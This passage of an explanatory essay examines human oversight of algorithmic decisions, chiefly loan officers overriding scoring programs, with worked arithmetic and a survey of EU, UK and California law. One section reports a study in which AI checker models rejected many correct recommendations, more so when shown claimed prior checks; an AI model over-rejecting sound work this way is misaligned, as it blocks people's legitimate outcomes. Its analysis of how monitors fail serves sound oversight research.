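The rule depends on p, which is hard to estimate. Suppose a bank's model is right on 65% of 200 difficult files. The bank's officer is right on 80% of all files, so the bank passes her these 200 and expects 160 correct decisions. But the files are difficult for her too, and she is right on only 60% of them. The bank gets 120 correct decisions instead of the 130 the model would have made, and it has also paid for 200 reviews.

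The opposite mistake is harder to discover. If the bank assumes she would be right on 60% of the files when the true figure is 80%, it leaves them to the model, which makes 70 errors where she would have made 40. Because she never sees those files, the bank collects no evidence that it has underestimated her. It could collect that evidence by sending her a small random sample of files regardless of the rule.

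Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) ran into several of these difficulties in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with more than 420 lay people on questions about general knowledge, science, long texts and deception. The model answered 68.9% of the 952 test questions correctly, and the participants' majority vote was correct on 49.9%. The researchers used part of their data to choose confidence levels at which to switch from the model's answer to the participants', then tested these rules on the rest.

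The best rule raised accuracy to 69.3%, an improvement far too small for the study to distinguish from zero. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule would have reached almost 78%. The actual rules could not identify these questions because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

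The questions on which the model was least confident were also hard for people. On 122 of these, the model was right 37.7% of the time and people without help 28.4%. Xu and colleagues then showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose to 38.3%, but the benefit was uneven:

| | Change in people's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Questions the model got right | +17.4 percentage points |
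| Questions the model got wrong | +5.3 percentage points, within chance |

The help mostly led people to adopt correct answers that the model would have given on its own. People also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was right.

Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and having people answer those on which the model's confidence was low. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts but lowered it by almost 42 on graduate-level science, though each figure comes from only a few questions. It made no difference on deception, where the model's smaller questions were about the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and did not cover whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously.

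Experts might have done better than these participants, especially in science. But before using deferral, a bank should check that its model is less confident when it is wrong, and measure its officers' accuracy on the files it plans to send them.

### Which reasons count

The bank can still limit what the officer may do with a file after she receives it. The case for such limits is mostly indirect, based on evidence about why overrides fail and the experience of places that already have similar rules.

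The mildest limit is to require a written reason for every override. The effort of writing one should discourage overrides based on a vague impression, and the record can be checked against the outcome. But people can write a reason for almost anything, and in Kentucky, judges who departed from the recommendation needed to write only a few words. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of Albright's study, judges there overrode the recommendation with a harsher decision more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. The requirement did not prevent this disparity, though we don't know what judges would have done without it.

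Also, if monitors must explain only their overrides, accepting a wrong output is easier than changing it. The bank could reduce this imbalance by asking them to explain a random sample of their acceptances too.

A stricter rule would allow an override only if the officer can name a relevant fact that the program did not use. In the example of Ann and Ben, the two hypothetical officers, the bank would make 800 correct decisions out of 1,000 if they overrode the program wherever they disagreed with it, and 940 if they could override it only on files with a letter about a new job.

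Professionals seem to use private information when they can. Lee and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Schechtman and colleagues at Georgia State University, where an algorithm helped advisers decide which students to contact. About two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on facts outside the algorithm. But the trial did not test a rule that limits people to such facts, and the less accurate bail judges also relied on facts outside the algorithm, but the facts they used were unhelpful. The bank would need to list facts that have proved informative and also allow rare ones that nobody could have listed.

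The rule can also block overrides meant to correct unfairness. An officer who thinks the program penalises part-time work too heavily objects to how it uses existing information about the applicant. She has no new fact to add, so the rule would forbid her override. The bank would need another way to handle such objections, preferably one that leads to changing the program rather than a single decision.

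### A second opinion

The bank could also require a second person to approve each override. Take the officer from earlier who, out of 1,000 recommendations, corrects 60 errors and spoils 90 correct outputs. The result depends on how well the second person tells her good overrides from her bad ones:

| Second reviewer | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Net change in correct decisions |
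|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 90 | −30 |
| Approves half of the overrides at random | 30 | 45 | −15 |
| Approves 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones | 48 | 36 | +12 |

Even a reviewer who decides by coin toss halves the damage, because only half the overrides go through. An improvement in decisions after the bank introduces second approval therefore does not prove that reviewers can tell right overrides from wrong ones. To produce a net gain in this example, they must approve right overrides more than one and a half times as often as wrong ones.

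Second approval adds fairly little work, since the reviewer sees 150 files instead of 1,000, but it cannot correct the 40 errors that the officer missed. More errors may go uncorrected if she stops proposing overrides to avoid the trouble. In Catalonia, prison officials use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend, and a different person has to validate any change to its estimate. According to Agudo and colleagues, officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time. The approval requirement may be one reason, but the officials may also simply trust the system. Requiring approval does not always make overrides rare. The call workers in Allegheny County often closed high-risk calls even though they needed a supervisor's approval.

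Agudo and colleagues propose reversing the roles. A person would decide first, the AI system would point out possible mistakes, and an auditor or committee would settle any disagreement. With officers like Ann and Ben, who disagree with the program on 260 of 1,000 files, the auditor or committee would have to settle all 260.

The second reviewer could also be an AI model. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on checking restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Half of the recommendations broke one of the customer's requirements, and a review that revealed the problem was always available. The models caught at least 99% of these errors on average, but they also rejected 39% of the correct recommendations. This rose to 60% when each recommendation came with a detailed account of how another AI system had supposedly checked it. The detailed accounts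 lowered the models' threshold for rejecting but did not make them worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Two of the five models hardly reacted to these accounts, and labelling each review with the restaurant's name considerably reduced the false rejections. The study does not show how well such models find errors when the evidence is missing or hard to spot, as it often is in decisions about people.

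### Testing the monitors

Chen and colleagues recommend tracking how often AI checkers reject work that is known to be good. A bank could do the same with its officers by mixing test files into their work and recording the right decision for each in advance. Some files would carry a wrong recommendation and others a correct one that looks odd. The bank would need both kinds, because an officer who overrode everything would get a perfect score if the test files contained only errors.

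Judging one officer takes many test files. If she overrides 12 of 20 planted errors, the true share she would catch could be between about 36% and 81%. If she overrides 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The bank can also plant only errors that someone could recognise from a single file, such as a mistyped income, which rules out testing whether she catches badly estimated risks.

Planted errors might also keep officers alert when real ones are rare, but they can lead officers to override too many correct recommendations. Suppose a program makes 20 errors in 1,000 files and the bank adds 100 files with planted errors. Almost 11% of the recommendations an officer sees are now wrong. If her discernment is the same as before (a d′ of 1.53) and she sets the best threshold for that error rate, she will correct about five of the real errors and spoil about 16 correct recommendations.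 The bank can undo her mistakes on the test files but not on the real ones. It could add enough correct test files to keep the error rate at 2%, but errors would then be as rare as before, and her attention might drift again.

Walter argues that institutions should test whether human monitors prevent harm before relying on them, and should not rely on them if they do not. The simplest test would compare outcomes under human oversight with those that would have followed without any intervention.

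A bank could use the same results to decide who gets the power to override. Bail judges differ greatly in how good their overrides are, and a judge's earlier record partly predicts her later one. The bank could therefore let new officers record which decisions they would change, without changing them, and give the power to override only to those whose proposed changes prove right more often than not.

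A bank would need a long time to learn which officers to trust with overrides. Suppose 60% of an officer's overrides are right. To have an 80% chance of showing that she is better than a coin toss, with a 5% risk of a false positive, the bank needs to know the outcome of about 150 of her overrides. If she reviews 20 files a week and overrides one in 20, that will take nearly three years and 3,000 files. Pooling the officers' records would show much sooner whether their overrides help on the whole, but not which officers to trust.

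### Auditing final decisions by group

A bank that pools all its officers' decisions to check for gaps between groups should audit the final decisions as well as the program's outputs, because monitors can narrow or widen a gap. Call workers in Allegheny County narrowed a racial gap compared with the algorithm alone, but Albright, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that judges in Kentucky widened one.

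Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and officers override 100 recommendations in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals recommended by the program | 600 | 500 |
| Refusals that officers changed to approvals | 70 | 30 |
| Approvals that officers changed to refusals | 30 | 70 |
| Final approvals | 640 | 460 |

The gap between the groups grew from 10 percentage points in the program's recommendations to 18 points in the final decisions. An audit of the program alone would miss this increase, and so would an audit of override rates, since officers changed 10% of the recommendations in each group.

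The larger gap gives the bank a reason to read the 70 files from group B in which an officer turned an approval into a refusal, and compare them with the 30 such files from group A. The gap doesn't prove that any particular override was wrong, since the officers may have had good reasons.

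## What does the law require of the monitor?

A law can require that a monitor is present, that she can override, that she is competent, or that the decisions get better. Many rules make the first two demands. Ben Green, who co-wrote the experiments on risk scores, found 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in a 2022 survey. The following table compares the main rules in the EU, the UK and California:

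| Rule | Presence | Power to override | Competence | Better decisions | Harmful overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes, under official guidelines | Yes, under official guidelines | No | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only as an aim, to reduce risks from the system | Not mentioned |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Yes, or safeguards afterwards | Not spelled out | Not spelled out | No | Not mentioned |
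| California, SB 947 | Yes, for firing and discipline | Yes, the reviewer can block the output | No | No | Not mentioned |

### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan usually has such an effect. A bank may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. Where the bank relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

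A monitor can therefore have two legal functions. A loan officer who reviews each recommendation before it takes effect may keep the decision outside Article 22. If an officer only handles complaints, the bank's decision is still automated, but she is one of the safeguards that make it lawful.

This gives a bank a reason to put somebody's name on every file. But the EU's official guidelines on Article 22 require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and warn that companies cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement" (both quoted by the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, in *Meaningful Human Intervention*, 2025). The guidelines also require the monitor to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data.

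If the monitor rubber-stamps the algorithm's output, the decision counts as automated. It can still be legal, but only if one of the three exceptions applies and the bank provides the safeguards that go with it.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a person made the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and supplies the scores to banks. It argued that it only produced the score and that the bank decided. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. The Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of the Dutch parliament, explains that under this ruling Article 22 applies even when a person takes the final decision, if the outcome depends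 mainly on an automated score.

The ruling does not specify how often a bank can follow a score before it relies on the score too much. This leaves some uncertainty even for an officer who examines every file but rarely finds a reason to depart from a very accurate score.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the reviewers themselves in two April 2023 rulings on ride-hailing companies. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and it told the court that a specialist team had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that this review was much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not explained how qualified the employees were. In the other case, the court applied the rules on automated decisions to Ola's use of fraud scores and earnings profiles.

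The drivers in these cases asked for information about how the systems worked, so the court had to decide whether the decisions were automated, but not whether they were correct. The Uber ruling is still useful to anyone designing a review process because it shows that a company must be able to prove what its reviewers did, and that saying a team looked at the file is not enough.

### What the Dutch regulator looks for

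*Meaningful Human Intervention*, a consultation draft from March 2025, turns the short phrases in the EU guidelines into questions an organisation can answer about its own process, such as how many cases each monitor handles a day, what she sees first on her screen and what happens to her if she overrides the algorithm. The regulator stresses that these questions are not a checklist. It announced the final guidance in July 2025 in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

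Much of the draft concerns private information. A monitor who cannot consider facts beyond the algorithm's inputs may not be contributing enough, in which case the decision could still count as solely automated. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives an example of a glaring error, in which a fraud system flags an exceptionally large amount because somebody misplaced a comma. A person would quickly recognise the typing error. Another glaring error would be a system drawing the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the address is missing because the person has a protected residential address.

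The regulator also says that formal authority is not enough, and that the monitor must be able to override the algorithm in practice and must do so when necessary. In Poland's employment offices, according to a handbook for advisors, the system recorded every change they made. A trainer also warned staff not to correct the categories because the ministry would check. Advisors rarely went against the algorithm. The regulator recommends that organisations check the quality of monitors' work but do not punish them for mistakes. It sets no minimum time per case, because a decision with small consequences may need less time than one with large consequences.

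Competence includes some understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results, how often it is wrong and which groups it flags more often. The draft cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train its staff not to accept the algorithm's results uncritically. The regulator suggests using a team where no one person could master both the subject and the technology, as may happen in medicine.

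Unlike the laws in the table, the draft discusses algorithm aversion. It also warns that people may add their own biases, so it does not assume that considering more facts always helps.

Its practical advice is less balanced. To test monitors, it suggests introducing misleading data or wrong outputs and checking whether they notice, but it doesn't suggest including correct outputs that look odd. It also considers human involvement less meaningful when a person only checks a finished output, and it asks whether monitors use their own judgement in every case. A bank that took this advice too literally could push its officers towards deciding each file afresh. The suggestion that organisations give monitors feedback on their accuracy would help to correct this.

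In separate advice on algorithms that select people for checks, the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), required agencies to investigate and address the risk of discrimination beforehand, and to reassess it periodically. Only then may they use the algorithm without specific legislation, and meaningful human intervention must follow. Addressing discrimination first is sensible because a monitor can hardly detect a gap between groups from individual files.

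### The AI Act, clause by clause

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions, while the EU's AI Act regulates the systems. Most of the Act's duties concern systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and credit assessment. It distinguishes between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, such as a bank that buys a scoring program.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under its second paragraph, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that may emerge when somebody uses the system. This is the closest the law comes to requiring good results, but it covers only harm from the system. It doesn't cover harm the monitor causes by overturning a correct decision, as when a prejudiced officer refuses a loan that a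 program correctly recommended.

The measures must also suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must reach the deployer in a form that enables monitors, as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect anomalies and unexpected performance. This corresponds to Sterz and colleagues' condition of epistemic access. It will help most with malfunctions, such as the faulty scores in Allegheny County, and least with risks that the program estimates slightly wrongly.
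- Remain aware of automation bias. The clause does not mention algorithm aversion, and a warning about only one of the two may simply lower a monitor's threshold.
- Interpret the output correctly. Although the clause does not mention harmful overrides, it could prevent some by officers who take a single default as proof that the program was wrong.
- Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The clause gives the monitor this power without requiring her to have a good reason.
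- Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely, for example with a stop button. This matters more for a machine than for a loan recommendation, though a bank could also use it to suspend a program that had started to produce absurd scores.

The last paragraph adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. A deployer must not act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This makes it harder to accept an output, unlike a rule that requires second approval for overrides. That is reasonable if wrongly identifying someone does more harm than missing a match. But EU or national law can waive the rule in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match may be especially harmful.

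Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as reproduced in Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. A bank that gives the job to an untrained temporary worker, or to someone whose manager forbids overrides, would break this rule even if every decision turned out well.

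The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions for use and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system's operation and generally keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, as the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out. None of these duties requires the deployer to check whether its monitors' overrides are right.

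### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

Banks and employers do not yet have to comply with these two articles. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in employment, education and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
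| Systems embedded in products that EU safety law regulates | 2 August 2028 |

The general deadline was originally 2 August 2026. The National Law Review lists credit assessment and law enforcement among the stand-alone uses, and medical devices among the regulated products. The loan officer's bank therefore has until December 2027 to comply, and a hospital whose scanning software falls under the rules for medical devices has until August 2028.

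The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but three of its other amendments affect monitors. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, shows them in full.

First, the Act now only requires organisations to take measures that support their staff's "AI literacy", and they do not have to guarantee a specific level for any individual. Article 26 still requires competent monitors for high-risk systems, so this change mostly affects people who work with other systems.

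The second amendment lets the Commission limit some requirements, including those in Article 14, for AI in certain regulated products where existing safety law gives equivalent or better protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify the details. Radiologists and their hospitals may therefore have somewhat different oversight rules from banks.

Under the amendment, deployers of high-risk systems may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Other data must be insufficient for the purpose, and deployers must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. This could remove an obstacle to auditing decisions by group, since many banks do not know their applicants' ethnic origin. But the amendment expressly creates no duty to look for bias, so a bank can still choose not to collect the data.

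### A standard based on results

The EDPS sets a higher standard in its 2025 paper on human oversight. It calls oversight "meaningful" if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. A monitor who corrects 60 errors but overturns 90 correct decisions fails both tests, however much authority and training she has.

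The EDPS says its paper is not a legal interpretation, so nobody can sue a bank for not following it. Some of its recommendations would still help a bank comply with the AI Act. It recommends including cases where the system failed in monitors' training, and instructing monitors whether to watch more for false positives or false negatives. Such instructions would give an officer some idea of where to set her threshold, which the Act does not specify.

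The paper also describes how airport security uses planted errors. Staff who screen luggage see images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and learn immediately whether they caught each one. One principle the paper takes from the legal scholar Johann Laux is that institutions should publish the results of empirical tests of their human oversight. If this became law, banks would have to collect evidence that current law does not require.

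### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since loosened the rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now generally automate significant decisions without relying on one of the three old exceptions. Stricter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

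Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour, such as credit scoring. As in the SCHUFA case, having a person at the end of the process is not enough to show meaningful involvement if the score has largely determined the result. The law does not list the powers or skills that make involvement meaningful, though ministers can make regulations about which cases qualify.

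If a decision is solely automated, the organisation must tell the person affected and let them comment on the decision, contest it and obtain human intervention. The monitor therefore often reviews a decision only after someone complains, so she will rarely see a loan that the bank should have refused.

In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee can only recommend legislation, so the 2025 Act remains the main law on automated decisions about people.

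### California's SB 947

California's governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. It applies from 1 July 2027 to decisions to discipline or fire employees. The office of its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, had said in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) that the act would be the first such law in the United States.

The text of the Act in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, sets out how the review works:

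1. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone.
2. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must have a person corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses.
3. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.
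4. The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on a system and that a person reviewed and corroborated the output. The employee can ask for a description of the data about him that the system used.

California's requirement is more specific than EU law about what the monitor does with each case. But she can corroborate an output using the same data that produced it, which will not reveal a missing fact. The Dutch regulator imagines a warehouse system that flags an employee for clocking in late on a day when he had a dentist's appointment. A reviewer in California who looked only at the clock-in time would find that he was late and could corroborate the output. Under the Dutch regulator's draft, she should have room to consider the appointment.

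The Act guards only against wrongful dismissals. It requires a check before an employer fires someone, but not when a system clears an employee who has harassed a colleague. A reviewer who blocks a justified dismissal does not break the law either. A legislature may reasonably decide that wrongful dismissals are worse than these other errors, but the Act leaves the employer to weigh the others.

Once an employee shows that the employer used a system, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This should encourage employers to keep records of each review. But the civil penalty is only $500 per violation, although courts can also award damages. The Act has no provision on the reviewer's training, and unions can waive the Act in a collective agreement that provides other protection from algorithmic management.

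The legislature narrowed the bill before passing it. According to the versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an earlier text covered "workers" and applied to "deactivation", the term for shutting a driver out of an app. The main provisions now cover "employees" and decisions to discipline or terminate. This may exclude drivers like those in the Amsterdam cases, depending on whether California law treats them as employees.

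### A reviewer who accepts 98% of outputs

Suppose a bank's program recommends refusing 1,000 applicants. The loan officer accepts 980 of the recommendations and overrides 20. A rejected applicant claims that the officer rubber-stamps the program's recommendations.

The 98% does not settle the question, because an override rate doesn't show which overrides were right. At her best threshold, the officer in the earlier calculations would override only about 4% of outputs from a program that was wrong in 10% of cases. No law discussed here sets a minimum number of overrides. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats the rate as a starting point for further investigation, and the following evidence would be more useful:

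| Evidence | Suggests meaningful review | Suggests a rubber stamp |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the logs | 12 minutes per file on average, and longer for unusual files | 20 seconds per file |
| Information | She reads the payslips and can phone the applicant | She sees only the score |
| Authority | Her 20 overrides took effect without trouble | Her manager discourages overrides |
| Competence | She knows what the program leaves out and how often it is wrong | She has had no training |
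| Notes on accepted refusals | They mention facts about the particular applicant | They all contain the same sentence |
| Test files | She catches 15 of 20 planted errors and accepts 18 of 20 correct refusals that look odd | She catches one of 20 planted errors |

The 1,000 files would take her five 40-hour weeks at 12 minutes each, or less than six hours at 20 seconds each.

If the evidence matches the middle column, the bank has a good argument that Article 22 does not apply. The SCHUFA ruling still creates some risk, because a court could find that the score largely determined the 980 refusals. Notes that give independent reasons for each refusal would reduce that risk. Article 22 protects each applicant separately, so if the monitor spent ten seconds on one applicant's file, her care with the other 999 does not help the bank much in that applicant's case.

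If the evidence matches the right-hand column, the decisions probably count as automated under both EU and UK law. In the EU, the bank would have to show that one of the three exceptions applied. In the UK, it could more easily justify automating the decisions but would still owe the applicant the safeguards. From December 2027, the bank would also breach Article 26 of the AI Act by not giving the monitor training and authority.

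If a California employer's reviewer confirmed 98% of proposed dismissals, the employer would need a record of what she checked in each case. Twenty seconds might conceivably be enough to compare an algorithm's output with the attendance data behind it. Courts have not yet had to decide how thorough corroboration must be.

Suppose the officer does everything in the middle column, but only six of the 20 people she approved repay their loans. She has corrected six errors and made 14 harmful overrides, so the bank would have made eight more correct decisions without her. Her review is just as meaningful under Article 22, and the AI Act does not forbid overrides that turn out badly. If she had instead studied every file and accepted all 1,000 refusals, the bank would have made better decisions. But it might have found it harder to convince a court that her review was more than symbolic, so its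 lawyers might reasonably want her to override some refusals.

Discrimination law applies to her overrides. If 18 of the 20 approvals went to men while she left similar refusals of women unchanged, those women could have a claim against the bank, even if the program had treated everyone alike.

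## Should monitors keep the power to override?

A loan officer can comply with the law and still make her bank's decisions worse. Some researchers conclude that institutions should stop relying on monitors without proof that they help. Others would keep monitors for reasons mostly unrelated to accuracy.

### Proof before an agency uses an algorithm

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, sorted 41 laws, guidelines and other documents by what they expect of people. Twenty restrict decisions that a system makes alone, 14 emphasise officials' discretion to depart from an output, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that none of these approaches protects people reliably:

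- Restrictions on solely automated decisions change little, because people already make the final decision in most high-stakes government uses. Where they don't, an agency can add a token reviewer.
- Discretion allows officials to override the algorithm, but they tend to override the wrong outputs.
- Meaningful involvement usually means that the monitor can disagree with the algorithm, understands it and weighs all the relevant information. But explanations often fail to help people find errors, and automation bias persists even after training. Algorithms also change what people pay attention to. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, seeing a risk score made people give more weight to risk compared with other considerations.

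Green traces much of the problem to a mismatch that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. An agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which can be harder than making their own.

Green's second complaint is that requiring human oversight makes faulty algorithms look safe. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that can't change a sentence, and that if the score can change it, the court's worries about errors and due process remain. The court's position is less contradictory if a score may affect the sentence in a close case, but judges' discretion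 doesn't make the score more accurate.

Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would first ask whether the use is unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is, as he believes police facial recognition is. If not, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm is open to inspection and has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness for the task. The answers suggest who should decide:

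| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is less trustworthy | Mainly or only people, using the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| Algorithm is more trustworthy | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, using the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency must also show that people can oversee the algorithm and that using it improves decisions. Green suggests testing this in experiments, first with lay people and then with the officials who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology. City departments may not use the technology until the City Council has discussed their reports in public and approved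 its use.

The main difficulty with Green's two conditions is that an algorithm can improve decisions even when people are bad at overseeing it. In his own experiments with Chen, participants predicted better when they saw the algorithm's estimate, but they would have done better still by copying it. Such a tool meets only one of the conditions, so an agency might have to keep making worse decisions without it.

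Green could reply that the agency should then call the tool an aid and stop presenting its staff as a safeguard. He also points out that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its decisions in other ways. But his summary of the evidence is probably too pessimistic for some jobs. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County coped fairly well with faulty scores, and the judge in Dane County made fewer mistakes than the court would have made by following every recommendation.

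### Keeping monitors where tests show that they help

Walter cites the Allegheny County workers as a reason to keep human oversight where it works. Green explicitly rejects simply removing oversight, so Walter is wrong to describe him as wanting to abandon it altogether. Both want evidence that oversight works. Green also asks whether the agency should use the algorithm at all, and he wants the public to have a say.

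In 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, Walter wanted Article 14 to acknowledge the risks of human oversight, and assessments of high-risk systems to test whether people can judge the algorithm's advice and overrule it when necessary. He also wanted the Act to limit or prohibit human oversight where it failed to prevent harm or caused new harm. The Act as adopted doesn't require those tests.

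An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine makes a similar proposal, with mandatory randomised trials. Walter's brief would remove the monitor if oversight failed, but the article argues that a system should not be used in its current form if it shows biases that human oversight cannot prevent.

Which is better depends on how well people decide without the algorithm. Walter's simplest test compares decisions under human oversight with those the algorithm would have made alone, so it can't answer that question. Suppose a bank tests two programs on 1,000 applications each:

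| Correct decisions | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 900 | 700 |
| Officer with the program | 870 | 750 |
| Officer alone | 800 | 800 |

The bank should remove the officer's power to override program A. It would do better to drop program B, but Walter's simplest test would lead it to keep both the program and the officer, because the test shows that oversight adds 50 correct decisions. A trial therefore needs a third group of cases that people decide alone. If a program discriminates, the monitor's failure to help doesn't by itself justify running the program without a monitor.

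Oversight is also hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily cover requirements such as monitors' awareness of their tendency to over-rely on a system. Results also depend on the workplace. A developer might test its program with well-trained volunteers who have ten minutes per file, then sell it to a bank whose officers have one minute. Green adds that judges' use of algorithms can change over time, so a good result may not last.

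These are reasons for the bank to repeat the tests with its own staff and workload, not to assume that oversight works. The bank would learn more about its monitors from even an imperfect test, with planted errors and correct files that look odd, than from their job description.

### Restricting overrides

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical diagnostic system that is right about 90% of patients and doctors who are right about 80%. It raises the question of how often the doctors could tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones. If the diagnosis is yes or no and the mistakes are independent, the doctors are in the same position as Ann and Ben, the two loan officers, who were right in only about 80 of their 260 disagreements with the program. Unless a doctor has some way to recognise the patients she is right about, the hospital would do better not to let her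 override the system.

Applying the same rule to everyone would also take the power from the few monitors who use it well. Among the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, the better group had a misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's. From the misconduct figures for the two groups and for all judges, we can estimate that this group made about 22% of the decisions. By this estimate, removing overrides only from the weaker judges would have lowered misconduct by about 2.7 points, compared with 2.4 points if all judges had lost them.

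The city would have lost about 0.3 points by treating all the judges alike. The real loss is probably smaller, since a judge's past record only partly predicts her future one. A city that can identify its better judges should still let them override, but if it can't, having a few good judges is a weak reason to let all of them override.

A better reason to keep the power to override is that the system may break down. In October 2013, Michigan began using a computer system called MiDAS for unemployment claims. According to Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, its algorithm had labelled 40,195 claims as fraudulent by 2015, and about 85% of those labels were false. When people worked with the system, about 44% of the fraud findings were still false. The people may have handled different claims, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure their effect exactly.

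Whether a bank should let an officer override its program to guard against faults depends on how often the program fails. Suppose an officer overrides 60% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. When the program is working normally, 10% of its recommendations are wrong, so in every 1,000 cases she corrects 60 errors but spoils 90 correct recommendations, a net loss of 30 correct decisions. If a fault makes half of the recommendations wrong, she corrects 300 errors and spoils 50 correct recommendations at the same override rates, a net gain of 250. She therefore improves the bank's decisions overall only if the program is faulty more than about 11% of the time, which is a high failure rate.

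The monitor can guard against a faulty program while overturning fewer correct decisions if she overrides only when she is much more suspicious. At the best threshold from the earlier calculations, she adds about 12 correct decisions per 1,000 when the program works normally and about 118 when it is faulty. During a fault she would still leave 375 of the 500 errors uncorrected, so the bank would also need a way to detect a fault in the program as a whole. It could let any officer report a suspicious pattern and have a specialist suspend the program, without giving officers the power to override individual outputs.

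Officers may not be able to take over when that happens. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by an AI system. He may lose the ability to spot missing clauses, because he learned it by drafting contracts himself. This argument has not been tested by measurement, but it applies even more strongly to officers who are not allowed to change anything. The bank could slow the loss of skill by having officers decide some files without the program. That would reduce accuracy somewhat, but it would also show the bank whether they could still do the job.

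### Reasons other than accuracy

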